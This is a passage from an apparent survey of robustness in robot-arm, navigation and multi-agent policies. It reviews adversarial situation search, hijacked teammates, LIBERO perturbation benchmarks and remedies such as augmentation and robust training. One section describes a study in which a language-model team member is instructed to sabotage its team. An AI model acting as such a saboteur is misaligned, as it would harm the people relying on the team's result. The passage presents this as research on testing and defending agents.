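3. Estimate the regret as an average over four repetitions.
4. Store the new situation if its cell is empty or holds one with lower regret.

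The cells keep the archive diverse. Without them, it could fill with slight variations of the worst mistake. Building on stored situations also helps, since a version that drew new random ones each time ended with lower regret.

TiZero was stronger than the reference policies in random situations. But in about 90% of the situations that MADRID found, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero, and in about 70% that policy scored against it. The videos show TiZero passing to players who are clearly offside and shooting into its own goal. TiZero's players always sprint and rely on blocking, so three defenders failed to stop an opponent who walked past them with the ball.

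These percentages don't measure how often TiZero makes mistakes in a match, because the search deliberately selects bad situations, some of which may never arise in normal play. Four repetitions are also few in a game where the same shot can go in or miss. Keeping the highest score in each cell then favours situations in which the reference policy was lucky. The recurring errors, such as the offside passes, are better evidence than any single regret value.

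Samvelyan and colleagues propose using these situations for further training. Samvelyan's thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), describes a related method, MAESTRO, that does train agents on high-regret cases. It selects each opponent together with an environment, because the opponent and the environment that are each hardest on average may not make the hardest combination.

### When the hostile agent is a teammate

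An attacker may also take over a member of the victim's own team. Liu and colleagues' analysis covers this case, because the attacker and the victim have opposite goals even if the agent under attack used to cooperate. They let the attacker choose that agent's action with probability ε at each step, while the agent follows its normal policy the rest of the time. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1 and γ is the discount factor, the victim's loss is at most

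2ε / (1 − γ)²

This limit is reassuring only when ε is very small. With γ = 0.99, the victim's total reward cannot exceed 100, and the limit reaches 100 at ε = 0.005, so it cannot rule out a total loss once the attacker controls one action in 200. Actual losses may be far smaller, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Partial control also makes an attack harder to notice, because the agent behaves normally most of the time. In RoboSumo, a partly controlled attacker could win as often as a fully controlled one while causing much less unusual behaviour.

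The 2025 study by Li, Mao and colleagues includes learned attacks on a single agent, which come close to one team member turning hostile. But its main results are correlations across many kinds of disturbance, so they don't show how much the team loses as a result. A developer worried about a hijacked drone would have to test for that directly.

A faulty agent can also mislead its teammates without hostile intent, as the false map reports in *AgentComm-Bench* and the false announcements in *MECoBench* showed. A deliberate attacker could presumably cause the same failures more often, though neither result measures that.

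A test with language models that only exchange text was more encouraging. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) asked teams to rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon or a fire on a yacht. In their standard procedure, four agents discuss the ranking for four rounds and then settle it by majority vote. In the sabotage test, the researchers gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to make the team fail. The teams' rankings became only slightly worse.

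Pappu and colleagues suggest that discussion diluted the saboteur's influence, just as it diluted the influence of experts. In their other tests, teams tended to compromise between expert and non-expert opinions, even when they knew who the expert was. On five sets of exam-style questions, the teams scored 6% to 41% below what they would have achieved by always following a member with the right answer. But dilution is only a hypothesis for the sabotage result. The majority vote alone might have limited the saboteur's influence, because the saboteur had only one vote in four.

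Neither explanation necessarily applies to a team of robots. The text-only teams gave a single answer after everyone had spoken, and each member could judge for itself whether oxygen matters more than matches. In a house, perhaps only one robot has been in the bathroom, so the others have nothing to check its report against. Physical actions also take effect before the team can vote on them. If four robots are carrying a table and one suddenly pulls sideways, the other three have to absorb the force at once, and they may drop the table before they agree that something is wrong.

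Adding honest agents doesn't always help. In *MECoBench*'s sequential tasks, agents depend on each other to pass objects on. A hostile agent in the only room with plates could keep them and so stop the others from laying the table, however many honest agents there were.

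## Are manipulation policies more or less robust?

Researchers have tested robot-arm policies under many more kinds of change than navigation agents, but the results don't show that either group is more robust. In one simulated benchmark, the success rates of 17 arm policies fell by an average of about 32 points when a change was present from the start of the task, and by 26.5 points when it was introduced partway through. Arm policies seem to handle reworded instructions much better than navigation agents do, but most of that difference comes from the choice of tasks and wordings.

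### Near-perfect scores on familiar tasks

Most of these tests build on LIBERO, a 2023 benchmark in which a simulated arm handles household objects. Researchers usually test policies on 40 of its tasks, in four suites of ten. According to *VLA-Trace* (2026), the Spatial suite tests reasoning about positions, such as picking up the bowl next to a ramekin. Object tests knowledge of objects, Goal tests whether the policy pursues the stated goal, and Long tests chores with several steps, such as turning on a stove and putting a moka pot on it.

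The best policies now score too close to 100% on LIBERO for the benchmark to distinguish them. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a 98.2% success rate for its own policy and gives 98.6% as the best published result. In *RoboSeed* (2026), the ABot-M0 policy completed all 500 attempts at LIBERO's Object tasks.

These scores are high partly because the test closely resembles the training. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that each test task has the same instruction, scene, objects and success criterion as a training task, and only the starting positions differ slightly. To show what this similarity can hide, they altered a task in which the arm is told to put the salad dressing in the basket. When they replaced the dressing with alphabet soup, the arm reached for the soup and grasped it. When they removed the dressing, the gripper closed where the bottle usually stood. When they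 replaced the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd", the arm made nearly the same movements as before.

The first two changes are diagnostic demonstrations because they make the task impossible, but moving the object is a fair perturbation. When Zhou and colleagues moved it by more than 0.2 simulator units, two well-known policies, OpenVLA and π₀, never succeeded. The newer π₀.₅ still succeeded sometimes at distances up to about 0.4.

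*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tests seven kinds of change separately. OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA, succeeded 69.6% of the time overall, with 93.3% on new backgrounds but only 31.9% when the arm started in a different pose. Since then, ABot-M0 has reached 80.0% across all 10,030 variants without extra training, and the policy in *ΔWAM* has reached 87.8%.

### Seventeen policies and 42 changes

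*LIBERO-Pro2.0* adds changes that occur while the arm is moving. It has 20 of these runtime shifts and 22 static shifts, which affect the task layout, the surroundings, the camera images, command execution, the robot's own state or the instruction. People reviewed every altered task to check that the arm could still complete it.

The researchers ran 17 published policies on eight tasks, two from each suite. They held these tasks out of the benchmark's own training data, but the policies' original training may have included them. Most of the published rates are multiples of 1/60, which implies 30 attempts at each task. A policy's result for one shift then comes from 240 attempts and has a standard error of up to about 3 points. The table shows average success rates in percent for eight of the policies.

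| Policy | Clean | Static shifts | Runtime shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5 | 68.7 | 81.8 |
| FastWAM | 97.8 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5 | 70.8 | 72.2 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 76.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 58.9 | 64.6 |
| π₀.₅ | 93.3 | 66.7 | 73.8 |
| OpenVLA | 64.6 | 33.9 | 36.4 |
| π₀ | 63.8 | 38.6 | 35.3 |
| Average of all 17 | 89.5 | 57.4 | 62.9 |

The first three are world-action models, which learn to predict how the scene will change as well as what to do. The other five are vision-language-action policies. π₀ had the smallest absolute drop under static shifts, 25 points, but its clean success rate was only 64%. It kept 60% of that rate, while MolmoAct2 kept 73% of its own.

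FastWAM beat π₀.₅ by 4.5 points in the clean condition but trailed it under both kinds of shift. Each runtime average is based on roughly 4,800 attempts, so random variation between attempts is unlikely to explain the reversal, although the attempts cover only eight tasks. The runtime reversal comes from a single category, in which objects move or something blocks the way. π₀.₅ succeeded 60.5% of the time in that category and FastWAM 43.6%. Over the other 14 runtime shifts, FastWAM led slightly, 81.5% to 79.6%, so a benchmark with fewer moving objects would have ranked the two policies as the clean test did.

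LingBot-VA had the best runtime average, but its results varied widely. It succeeded 92.5% of the time when an obstacle was in its path, while no other policy exceeded 23%. When it lost its grip on an object along the way, it recovered in only 3 of 240 attempts.

The timing of a change also affects success. LingBot-VA succeeded 57% of the time when the plate or basket stood in an unusual place from the start, but only 29% when it moved after the arm had grasped the object. Camera changes had the opposite effect: LingBot-VA succeeded 6% of the time when the camera was out of place from the start and 61% when it moved during the task, possibly because the arm had already done part of the task with a normal view. Some of the camera movements during the task were also temporary.

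### Do the policies use new images?

A policy might fail after a runtime shift because it doesn't react to what it now sees. To test this, the researchers froze the camera images of five policies just before the change, for about an eighth of the time the task normally takes. They then compared the benefit of live images with and without the change:

G = (S₁,live − S₁,frozen) − (S₀,live − S₀,frozen)

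S₁ is the success rate with the change and S₀ is the rate without it. Average G was negative for each of the five policies, from −4.1 points for π₀.₅ to −19.8 for OpenVLA-OFT, so live images helped less after a change than in normal conditions.

This measure is hard to interpret for a policy that nearly always fails. Without a change, live images raised OpenVLA-OFT's success from 45.6% to 97.1%. When the target moved, they raised it from 0% to 5.4%, which gives a G of −46.1. But with a live success rate of 5.4%, the benefit could not have been larger than 5.4 points. The success rates themselves show more:

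| Policy | Obstacle appears: live / frozen | Camera moves: live / frozen | Object drops: live / frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 16.8 / 13.8 | 38.3 / 21.3 | 18.3 / 1.3 |
| π₀.₅ | 21.1 / 41.3 | 16.3 / 38.8 | 65.3 / 19.4 |
| Anchor-Align | 13.9 / 25.6 | 12.1 / 19.4 | 21.9 / 12.5 |
| FastWAM | 18.3 / 36.3 | 16.6 / 30.6 | 38.2 / 19.4 |
| Cosmos Policy | 9.0 / 50.0 | 75.8 / 85.6 | 32.5 / 3.8 |

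The five policies reacted to new images, but often in the wrong way. All five used new images to find a dropped object, but four did better with old images when an obstacle appeared or the camera moved. Cosmos Policy succeeded in half of its attempts when it didn't see the obstacle at first and in 9% when it did, so seeing the obstacle seems to have done more harm than the obstacle itself. The humanoid runner in *You Shall Not Pass* also did better when it couldn't see its attacker.

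Processing images more often doesn't solve this. Arm policies usually predict a sequence of actions and carry out several of them before they process another image. Across five difficult runtime shifts, average success was 21.6% when the policies carried out the whole sequence, 24.1% with half of it, and 19.2% with an eighth.

### Two changes at once

The researchers also combined shifts, and some combinations lowered success far more than either shift alone. One static shift changed the size and position of an object and the opening it had to fit through, and the five policies succeeded 70% to 88% of the time. Another changed an object's colour or texture, and they succeeded 87% to 99% of the time. With both shifts together, they succeeded 9% to 13% of the time. If the two shifts caused failures independently, success should have stayed above 60%.

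The researchers conclude that robustness to single shifts doesn't reliably carry over to combinations. But the scores on combinations are suspiciously alike. They are close to 12.5%, or one task in eight, so the policies may have completed one task almost every time and failed the other seven. A new colour doesn't change whether an object fits through an opening. It would be odd for five different policies to fail so uniformly unless something about the combined set-up made those tasks harder.

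Other combinations of faults were easier for the policies than one of the faults alone. When an object blocked the place where the arm had to put something down, the five policies succeeded only 15% to 21% of the time. When the researchers also displaced the arm's joints, success rose to between 60% and 81%. Displacing the joints shouldn't help, so one event may have prevented or shortened the other. These results are a good reason to test combinations, but they don't establish how much robustness policies lose when faults coincide.

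### Reworded instructions

In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, paraphrased instructions lowered success by at most about 4 points for 15 of the 17 policies. The other two, FastWAM and π₀, lost 7.5 and 17.5 points. In *NavTrust*, navigation agents lost 13 to 40 points when their route instructions were rewritten, far more than most of the manipulation policies.

Arm policies might be unaffected by new wording because they hardly use the instruction. The arm that kept working after it received "fdsgfdsgsd" fits this explanation. Zhou and colleagues attribute such behaviour to memorised movements, but *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, which describes the same behaviour, cautions that it doesn't prove memorisation. A policy could also infer from the image which task belongs to the scene, then find the object by sight.

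*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) ran a stronger test, replacing every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". π₀ with an add-on from the paper still completed 96.2% of attempts in the Object suite, 79.0% in Spatial and 69.4% in Long, but only 5.4% in Goal. The scene usually reveals the task in the first three suites, but the Goal tasks share the same bowl, plate, stove and cabinet, so the image doesn't show whether the arm should put the bowl on the stove or on the plate.

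A policy that ignored every word could therefore do well in three of the four suites, and paraphrasing the instructions would not lower its scores there. But ignoring instructions can't explain the whole result. On the two Goal tasks in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, the 17 policies averaged 81.7% with paraphrased instructions and 82.5% with a new texture on the table. They must have followed the paraphrases, which were probably close to the original wording.

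Other paraphrases of the Goal tasks lower success rates much more. *CoBoVLA* (2026) reports that policies with success rates of 97% to 99% on the standard Goal tasks fall to between 46% and 76% on LIBERO-Para, a set of reworded versions. In *LIBERO-Plus*, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 99.0% of the time with altered instructions in the Object suite but only 53.2% in the Goal suite. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) finds that policies rank differently on LIBERO-Para and on a broader robustness test, and warns that language robustness scores depend heavily on how researchers alter the instructions.

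The Goal suite is the fairest comparison with navigation, because in both cases the camera image doesn't show what the goal is. On this suite, strong paraphrases lowered manipulation policies' scores by more than 20 points and sometimes by about 50, which is at least as much as *NavTrust*'s agents lost. Manipulation policies appear more robust mostly because they can solve some other tasks without reading the instruction.

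An irrelevant clause can also disrupt a policy that copes well with paraphrases. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven arm policies with 22 perturbations at three severities. With one irrelevant clause added to the original instruction, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 0.5% of the time and AVA-VLA 1.5%, while the other five policies kept roughly 60% to 73% of their unperturbed success rates.

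Smaller losses in *LIBERO-MOR* require more cautious interpretation. Image compression that a person would barely notice lowered success by 22 to 34 points in at least six of the seven policies, so something else in the perturbed runs may have lowered all their scores. Differences between faults are therefore more informative than differences from the clean score. The collapse to 0.5% is too large for this problem to explain.

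### Cameras, commands and recovery

The next table compares other kinds of change. The figures for arms are average success rates over the 17 policies in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, which averaged 89% in the clean condition. The navigation results come from the nearest equivalent tests, which are not matched to the arm tests.

| Change | Arm policies | Navigation agents |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded image quality | 83% | Reaching a coordinate: from 98.8% to 95.7% with motion blur, 33.6% with spatter |
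| Camera out of place from the start | 19% | About a tenth of performance lost with a new camera height |
| Lasting fault in timing or control | 10% | From 98.8% to 20.6% with a dead motor |
| Brief fault in commands | 79% | 19% to 36% of clean success lost to gusts |
| Sudden displacement of the robot | 71% | 81% to 95% of clean success lost to a bump |

Poor image quality lowered the success rates of 15 of the 17 arm policies by no more than about 5 points, but FastWAM's fell from 97.8% to 10%. Stronger blur does more harm. At the highest severity of motion blur in *LIBERO-MOR*, π₀.₅ succeeded 0.5% of the time and another policy, TBD-VLA, 64.5%. Navigation agents also range from almost unaffected to failing almost completely, so averages are a poor summary of either group.

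Moving the camera seems to hurt robot arms more than navigation agents. π₀.₅ failed all 240 attempts when its camera was out of place from the start. A likely reason is that arms need more precision. A policy that misjudges a direction by 5 degrees misplaces an object a metre away by about 9 cm, which still lets a navigation agent through a doorway but makes a gripper miss a mug. Individual policies again differ widely from the average, and π₀'s success rate fell only from 64% to 59%.

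Whether a second camera on the arm's wrist makes a policy more robust depends on the benchmark. In *LIBERO-Plus*, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 56.4% of the time under camera changes, while a version without the wrist camera succeeded only 10.4% of the time. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, the version with the wrist camera succeeded 15% of the time and the version without it 65%. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* changes different cameras in different tasks, so the wrist camera may have stayed reliable in *LIBERO-Plus* but caused errors in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*.

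Lasting execution faults are severe in both manipulation and navigation. Of the 17 arm policies, 15 succeeded in at most 5% of attempts when the timing or control settings were wrong throughout. The exceptions were X-VLA with 72% and LingBot-VA with 87%. Brief faults, such as a repeated command, did much less harm. In *LIBERO-MOR*, a lasting delay of five steps cut all seven policies to between 16% and 45% of their clean success, while randomly dropping a fifth of the commands did far less damage. A steady current also hurt navigation agents more than gusts of the same strength, although RobustNav's coordinate agent corrected a constant movement error fairly well.

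Arms recover from a sudden push better than navigation agents do. A camera that overlooks the table can still show the target after a push moves the arm, while a bump that turns a mobile robot can put the person it was following out of view. Arms also recover well when the gripper fails to close on its first attempt (79% average success), presumably because the scene still looks as it did before the grasp. After the arm drops an object, the object lies somewhere new, and average success falls to 25%.

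*LIBERO-Pro2.0* also tested three simple ways of helping five of the policies after a runtime shift. Returning the arm to its earlier pose changed average success by less than 3 points for four of them. Replaying movements from an undisturbed run made all five worse. Pausing raised success by 19 to 28 points for four policies, but the scores look odd because π₀.₅ scored exactly 93.1% under 10 of the 20 shifts, almost the same as its clean score. The disturbance may have passed during the pause, before the policy had to deal with it, in which case the gains would not show that the policy can recover.

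### Why the two groups cannot be ranked

The disturbance severities have no common unit. A position error of 5 cm hardly matters to a robot that may stop anywhere within 20 cm of its goal, but the same error can ruin a grasp. A comparison would at least need data on how often each disturbance occurs on real robots of both kinds.

The clean scores also measure different things. In LIBERO, the clean test nearly repeats the training tasks. RobustNav's agents had never seen the 15 flats they were tested in, so their clean score already includes the loss from unfamiliar surroundings. An arm policy suffers that loss only when the researchers change the scene, and it then counts against the policy's robustness. ETPNav also has fewer points to lose than LingBot-VA, because its clean score is 56% and LingBot-VA's is 98.5%.

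Many of the arm policies are large pretrained models that learned from demonstrations, while RobustNav's agents are much smaller networks that learned by trial and error. Some of the differences in robustness between arms and navigation agents might reverse if researchers swapped the training methods.

Comparisons within each field avoid most of these problems. In both fields, clean success does not reliably predict which policy will do best under a particular fault, as FastWAM and π₀.₅ show for arms and VLFM and WMNav for navigation. The damage in both fields also depends on how much a policy relies on the faulty input. When Chen and colleagues removed all readings of the arm's own position and joints, three policies fell to 7% of their clean success or less, while the other four did about as well as they had with occasional missing readings. In *NavTrust*, depth noise also affected VLFM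 and WMNav unequally.

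## Which remedies recover lost performance, and do they carry over?

Training an agent on a particular disturbance can recover most of the performance it loses to that disturbance. The benefit often shrinks or disappears when the test uses a different kind of disturbance, and researchers seldom report how well an agent trained this way performs without any disturbance.

### Early remedies for damaged cameras

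In 2021, Chattopadhyay and colleagues tried three remedies on their camera-only agent for reaching coordinates:

- Data augmentation alters the training images at random, so that the agent learns not to depend on details that the alterations remove. The researchers cropped the images, shifted them and changed their colours, but used none of the faults from the test.
- Self-supervised adaptation lets the agent keep learning after the fault appears, without rewards. During training, the agent also learns a second task whose correct answers are always available. In one version, the program rotates the image by a multiple of 90 degrees and the agent predicts the rotation. In another, the agent predicts which action it took between two images. Once the fault is present, it practises only this second task, which should adjust the parts of the network that both tasks use.
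- Supervised fine-tuning continues the navigation training, rewards included, with the fault present.

Adaptation and fine-tuning each took about 166,000 steps in the faulty conditions. That is only 0.2% of the original training, but a real robot taking one step per second would need 46 hours. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Remedy | Clean | Narrow view | Defocus blur | Cracked lens | Spatter |
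|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.82 | 42.49 | 75.89 | 82.07 | 33.58 |
| Augmentation | 98.45 | 71.70 | 81.26 | 88.44 | 23.93 |
| Adaptation by action prediction | 37.31 | 32.94 | 40.95 | 57.87 | 14.19 |
| Adaptation by rotation prediction | 94.63 | 50.59 | 79.16 | 60.42 | 61.06 |
| Fine-tuning with rewards | – | 72.88 | 97.18 | 96.54 | 91.81 |

Augmentation hardly changed the clean score. It helped most with the narrow view, which resembles the cropped training images, but it lowered success with spatter by 10 points.

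Rotation prediction nearly doubled success with spatter but lowered it by 22 points with a cracked lens. Learning this second task weakened the agent before any adaptation. With spatter, success was 23.48% at that stage, and adaptation then added 38 points. With the cracked lens, learning the task lowered success from 82.07% to 67.06%, and adaptation lowered it further to 60.42%. An owner would need to know which fault the robot has before switching adaptation on.

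Adapting by action prediction hurt performance in every condition. Even in the clean condition, where there was nothing to adapt to, success fell from 98.45% to 37.31%. Training on action prediction probably changed features that the navigation layers depend on, and without rewards the agent had no signal that it was getting worse.

Fine-tuning with rewards worked best, but Chattopadhyay and colleagues treat it as an upper bound. The reward depends on the remaining walking distance to the goal, which a simulator can compute but a robot in an unfamiliar flat cannot. Each agent also practised with the fault it was tested on, so these scores don't measure performance on other faults. With the narrow view, even fine-tuning did little better than augmentation, probably because much of the room stays out of sight.

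### Training on the test's own faults

Jiang and colleagues trained ETPNav, the instruction-following agent that uses colour and depth images, on the same kinds of fault they tested. They compared two forms of augmentation, one that draws a new fault for every frame and one that keeps the same fault for a whole episode.

They also tried distillation, in which an agent already trained with faults acts as a teacher. A second agent, the student, receives faulty images and learns to match the teacher's actions and internal features. Their third method, adapters, adds small layers that correct the signals inside a network while its original weights stay fixed. The table shows average retention of success.

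| Training method | Image faults | Depth faults |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, new fault every frame | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Augmentation, one fault per episode | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| The same, with the most damaging faults more often | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| One fault per episode, at higher severity | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Distillation | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Adapters | 0.33 | 0.89 |

Without treatment, ETPNav's retention under depth faults was 0.62. Training with one fault for a whole episode worked better than changing the fault at every frame. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is because ETPNav builds its map as it goes, and constantly changing faults make the map unstable. Per-frame training did better on four of the twelve faults. The difference was 6 points or less for three of them, but for the fourth, missing depth patches, ETPNav succeeded 51% of the time after per-frame training and 25% after per-episode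 training. With random depth noise, per-episode training did better, with a success rate of 59% compared with 33% for per-frame training.

Adapters gave the best result for depth but by far the worst for colour images, where success rates were between 14% and 30%. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch with the colour encoder, whose output preserves less of the scene's geometry than the depth encoder's. The colour adapters were probably worse than no treatment, because untreated ETPNav coped better with image faults than Uni-NaVid, which still had a retention of 0.64.

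These retention values match the success rates under faults divided by 65%, ETPNav's clean success rate before training, so they don't show whether training made it worse at navigating without faults. The training also covered every kind of fault in the test, so the results don't show how ETPNav would cope with a new kind.

Like sending every message twice in *AgentComm-Bench*, the fourth remedy leaves the agents unchanged. Before each episode, a language model rewrites the instruction once in the style of a standard set of navigation instructions, removing misleading phrases. A fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 raised average retention under instruction faults by 0.14 for NaVid, 0.20 for Uni-NaVid and 0.32 for ETPNav. OpenAI's o3, prompted but not fine-tuned, raised it by 0.03, 0.08 and 0.20 respectively. The fine-tuned model was better at removing misleading phrases, while o3 was better at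 undoing changes of tone. Neither model can restore a landmark that masking has removed, and rewriting may drop a detail from a sound instruction.

Jiang and colleagues also tried two of the remedies in their small trial on a real robot. After augmentation, ETPNav needed 42 steps instead of 50 in simulated low light and 46 instead of 52 with black frames, compared with 25 in clean conditions. When the instructions used professional wording, rewriting them with the model cut Uni-NaVid's route from 55 steps to 33. ETPNav had failed on these instructions, but with rewriting it arrived in 49 steps.

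### Averages and worst cases in training

Domain randomisation prepares an agent for physical conditions that its designers can't predict exactly. Across training episodes, the simulator draws new values for quantities such as friction, mass and motor strength. Let P be one set of conditions, D the distribution from which the simulator draws them, and J(π, P) the expected total reward of policy π under P. Training then looks for

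max over π of E[ J(π, P) ], with P drawn from D

Robust reinforcement learning, in its classical form, looks for the policy with the best result in the worst condition of a set 𝒫:

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of J(π, P)

This is a minimax problem. The designer picks a policy, and an imagined opponent then picks the condition in which that policy does worst.

Suppose a robot can carry a mug fast or slowly, and 10% of training episodes have a slippery floor:

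| Action | Dry floor | Slippery floor | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 | 9.0 | 0 |
| Slow | 6 | 5 | 5.9 | 5 |

Domain randomisation favours driving fast because its average score is higher. The minimax objective favours driving slowly, which scores 4 points less on every dry floor (the clean condition). Domain randomisation would also favour driving slowly if more than four-ninths of the training floors were slippery, so its result depends on how often the designer includes each condition.

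The minimax result depends on which conditions are in the set. If the designer adds a floor so icy that the robot earns 0 at either speed, the worst case is 0 for both speeds, and the objective no longer favors the slower one.

This example assumes that the robot can't tell the floors apart. A robot that can sense its wheels slipping could drive fast on dry floors and slowly on slippery ones. Training on varied floors encourages it to learn this, just as training with varied partners encourages a cooperating agent to watch what its partner does.

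### Twenty algorithms on 220 settings

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 robust algorithms with 6 standard ones on simulated walking, manipulation, navigation and driving tasks. Online algorithms keep training in the simulator, while offline algorithms learn only from recorded data. The table describes eight of the robust methods.

| Method | Data | What it changes in training | Intended target |
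|---|---|---|---|
| DR | Online | Draws new physical conditions (domain randomisation) | Physics |
| RARL | Online | A second policy pushes the robot with limited force | Physics |
| ATLA | Online or offline | A second policy alters the observations | Observations |
| ATLA-SA | Online | Adds memory to ATLA and steadies the agent's decisions | Observations |
| RSC | Online or offline | Rewrites past experience to break misleading associations | Meaning of the scene |
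| RFQI | Offline | Assumes the worst plausible next state when estimating reward | Physics |
| RORL | Offline | Makes the policy respond similarly to similar observations | Observations |
| FWM | Offline | Practises on futures generated by a learned model | Physics |

At the mildest of four severity levels, the robust algorithms outscored the standard ones by 10.3 points on average, on a scale where 0 and 100 are fixed reference scores for each task. Their lead was smallest at the highest level, at 5.1 points. In the walking tasks, the mildest level changes gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10%, and the highest changes them by 40%. Both groups did worse as the changes grew.

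This comparison mainly tests changes in physics. Of the 220 settings, 212 change the robot's body, motors or surroundings, eight interfere with its commands, and none changes what the robot observes.

A separate test of 44 settings covered more kinds of shift. DR with the standard algorithm SAC did best against changes in physics and delayed commands. ATLA-SA with PPO, another standard algorithm, did best against disturbed observations and actions. Each also led on a kind of shift it was not designed for, while RARL, which was designed for physical changes, led on none. Chen and colleagues conclude that a method's intended target doesn't reliably predict where it works best. Part of each lead may come from the underlying algorithm, since the two leading methods use different ones.

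Online methods often clearly outperformed the standard algorithms they build on, but most offline methods performed only about as well as theirs. One possible reason is that recorded data contains few examples of the shifted conditions.

Chen and colleagues combined changes in physics, delays and other faults in tests on a hopping robot and an arm that pushes an object. ATLA-SA, the best online method, and RORL, the best offline method, both fell below half of their scores without any shifts, and the combination hurt them more than any single shift did.

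A remedy can also restore success while making a robot less safe. In a test where a simulated arm opened a drawer under conditions outside the training range, domain randomisation and SPiDR, a method that also limits risk, both succeeded 99.6% of the time. But the arm stayed within its joint-strain limit in 84% of episodes with SPiDR and in none with domain randomisation. SPiDR also trains with randomised conditions, but adds a penalty where its predictions of the next state disagree.

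### An attacker that chooses its moment

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* that too much randomisation can considerably worsen a policy. Random conditions may also seldom expose a particular policy's weaknesses. They instead train an attacker that slightly alters both what a humanoid robot senses and the commands it sends to its joints.

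An attacker that acts at every step wastes much of its effort on moments when the robot is stable. The robot can also learn that it is always under attack and move too cautiously. Zhang and colleagues therefore charge the attacker a price λ for every step at which it acts. The attacker maximises

E[ Σₜ Rₜ ] − λ Σₜ bₜ

where Rₜ is its reward for destabilising the robot and bₜ is 1 if it attacks at step t and 0 if it doesn't. An attack is worthwhile only if it raises the attacker's expected reward by more than λ. The attacker learns to wait for critical moments, perhaps when the robot lands on one foot. Training then alternates between improving the attacker and improving the robot's policy.

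Zhang and colleagues report that the method made a real Unitree G1 humanoid more robust on difficult terrain and when imitating fast whole-body movements. This is some evidence that the gains carry over, because real terrain doesn't reproduce the attacker's exact disturbances. The robot could still be vulnerable to a different attacker, as the retrained runners in *You Shall Not Pass* were.

### Better settings for ordinary training

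In a 2025 study of 3,060 cooperating teams, Li and colleagues found large gains from tuning ordinary training settings alone. For each task, they chose the settings with the best combined score for clean reward, robustness and resilience. On average, clean reward rose by 52.60%, robustness by 34.78% and resilience by 60.34%.

Several settings generally helped:

- They saved the team at the point in training where its combined score was highest. Robustness and resilience can keep changing after clean reward has levelled off, so the final version may not be the best.
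- They let the critic, the network that estimates future reward, learn faster than the policy it evaluates.
- They replaced ReLU, a function inside the network that outputs zero for any negative input, with Leaky ReLU, which lets a small part of the input through. With ReLU, some units can output zero throughout training and then suddenly become active when a disturbance changes their input.
- They increased exploration for MAPPO and HAPPO, which exposes the agents to more situations.

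Giving all agents the same network, a common default, lowered performance on average, especially where agents have different roles. Li and colleagues still recommend it for teams of identical agents.

The reported gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Li and colleagues chose the settings using the same measures they report. The treated teams also don't necessarily keep a larger share of their performance under disturbance. If a team's clean reward rises by 52.60% and its reward under disturbance by 34.78%, the share it keeps falls by about 12%. These percentages are averages over different tasks, so the calculation is only a rough guide, but it suggests much of the gain in robustness was a gain in competence.

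To test whether the settings carry over, Li and colleagues applied them unchanged to ERNIE, a training method designed for robustness. Clean reward rose by 89.43%, robustness by 65.83% and resilience by 82.96%.

### Shifted demonstrations for robot arms

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* tests whether a robot-arm policy can learn robustness from a few examples. The researchers fine-tuned π₀.₅ on 1,600 demonstrations. Half show an arm completing tasks under five kinds of change, each in a static and a runtime version. The other half are ordinary LIBERO demonstrations, which should preserve the policy's existing skills. The table shows success rates in percent on eight tasks that the demonstrations with changes didn't include.

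| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Object moved | 61.9 | 68.8 |
| Plate or basket moved | 71.0 | 73.2 |
| Obstacle in the path | 19.8 | 96.3 |
| Camera out of place | 8.1 | 20.8 |
| Arm displaced | 78.7 | 91.7 |
| Average | 47.9 | 70.1 |

More than two-thirds of the average gain comes from the obstacle case. If that case were excluded, the average gain would be about 9 points. With the obstacle, the retrained policy did slightly better than the original policy without one (93.3%). It may have learned a wider path that avoids the obstacle's usual location even when no obstacle is there. A clean test of the retrained policy would show whether that path lowers performance when there is nothing to avoid.

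The policy had seen all five kinds of change in training, and the ordinary demonstrations covered all 40 LIBERO tasks, including the eight in the test. Only the combinations of change and task were new. The policy still failed in about four out of five attempts when the camera was out of place. The researchers suggest that a camera change requires the policy to relearn how images relate to movements, while the other changes leave that relation intact.

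In a harder test of carry-over on the same benchmark, a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on altered tasks from *LIBERO-Plus* did no better than one trained only on the four original suites. It succeeded 59.2% of the time under static shifts and 63.8% under runtime shifts, compared with 59.3% and 64.3% for the other version. Although *LIBERO-Plus* includes camera changes, the version trained on it did slightly worse under *LIBERO-Pro2.0*'s static changes to cameras and images, at 45.0% compared with 49.7%. Two other policies that the benchmark classes as robustness-oriented, Anchor-Align and RIPT-VLA, scored slightly below the average of all 17 policies under both static and runtime shifts.

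## Why is so little of this tested outside manipulation?

Robot arms still face more kinds of disturbance in tests than other agents do, but the gap has narrowed since 2025. Hardly any tests of arm policies include partners, opponents or messages. The clearest cause is that nearly all benchmarks for teams lack camera images, a way for agents to send messages, or both. Training teams and checking altered tasks also take a lot of work. Developers may also be more interested in manipulation, but the evidence for that is indirect.

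### What the main tests cover

The table shows which disturbances twelve tests introduce. It leaves out tests that only score plans or answers about images. The last row is a set of tests for robot arms that Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) generated automatically in *EAST*. "Partly" means that a test imitates the disturbance, as RobustNav does with slippery floors, or covers a special case of it.

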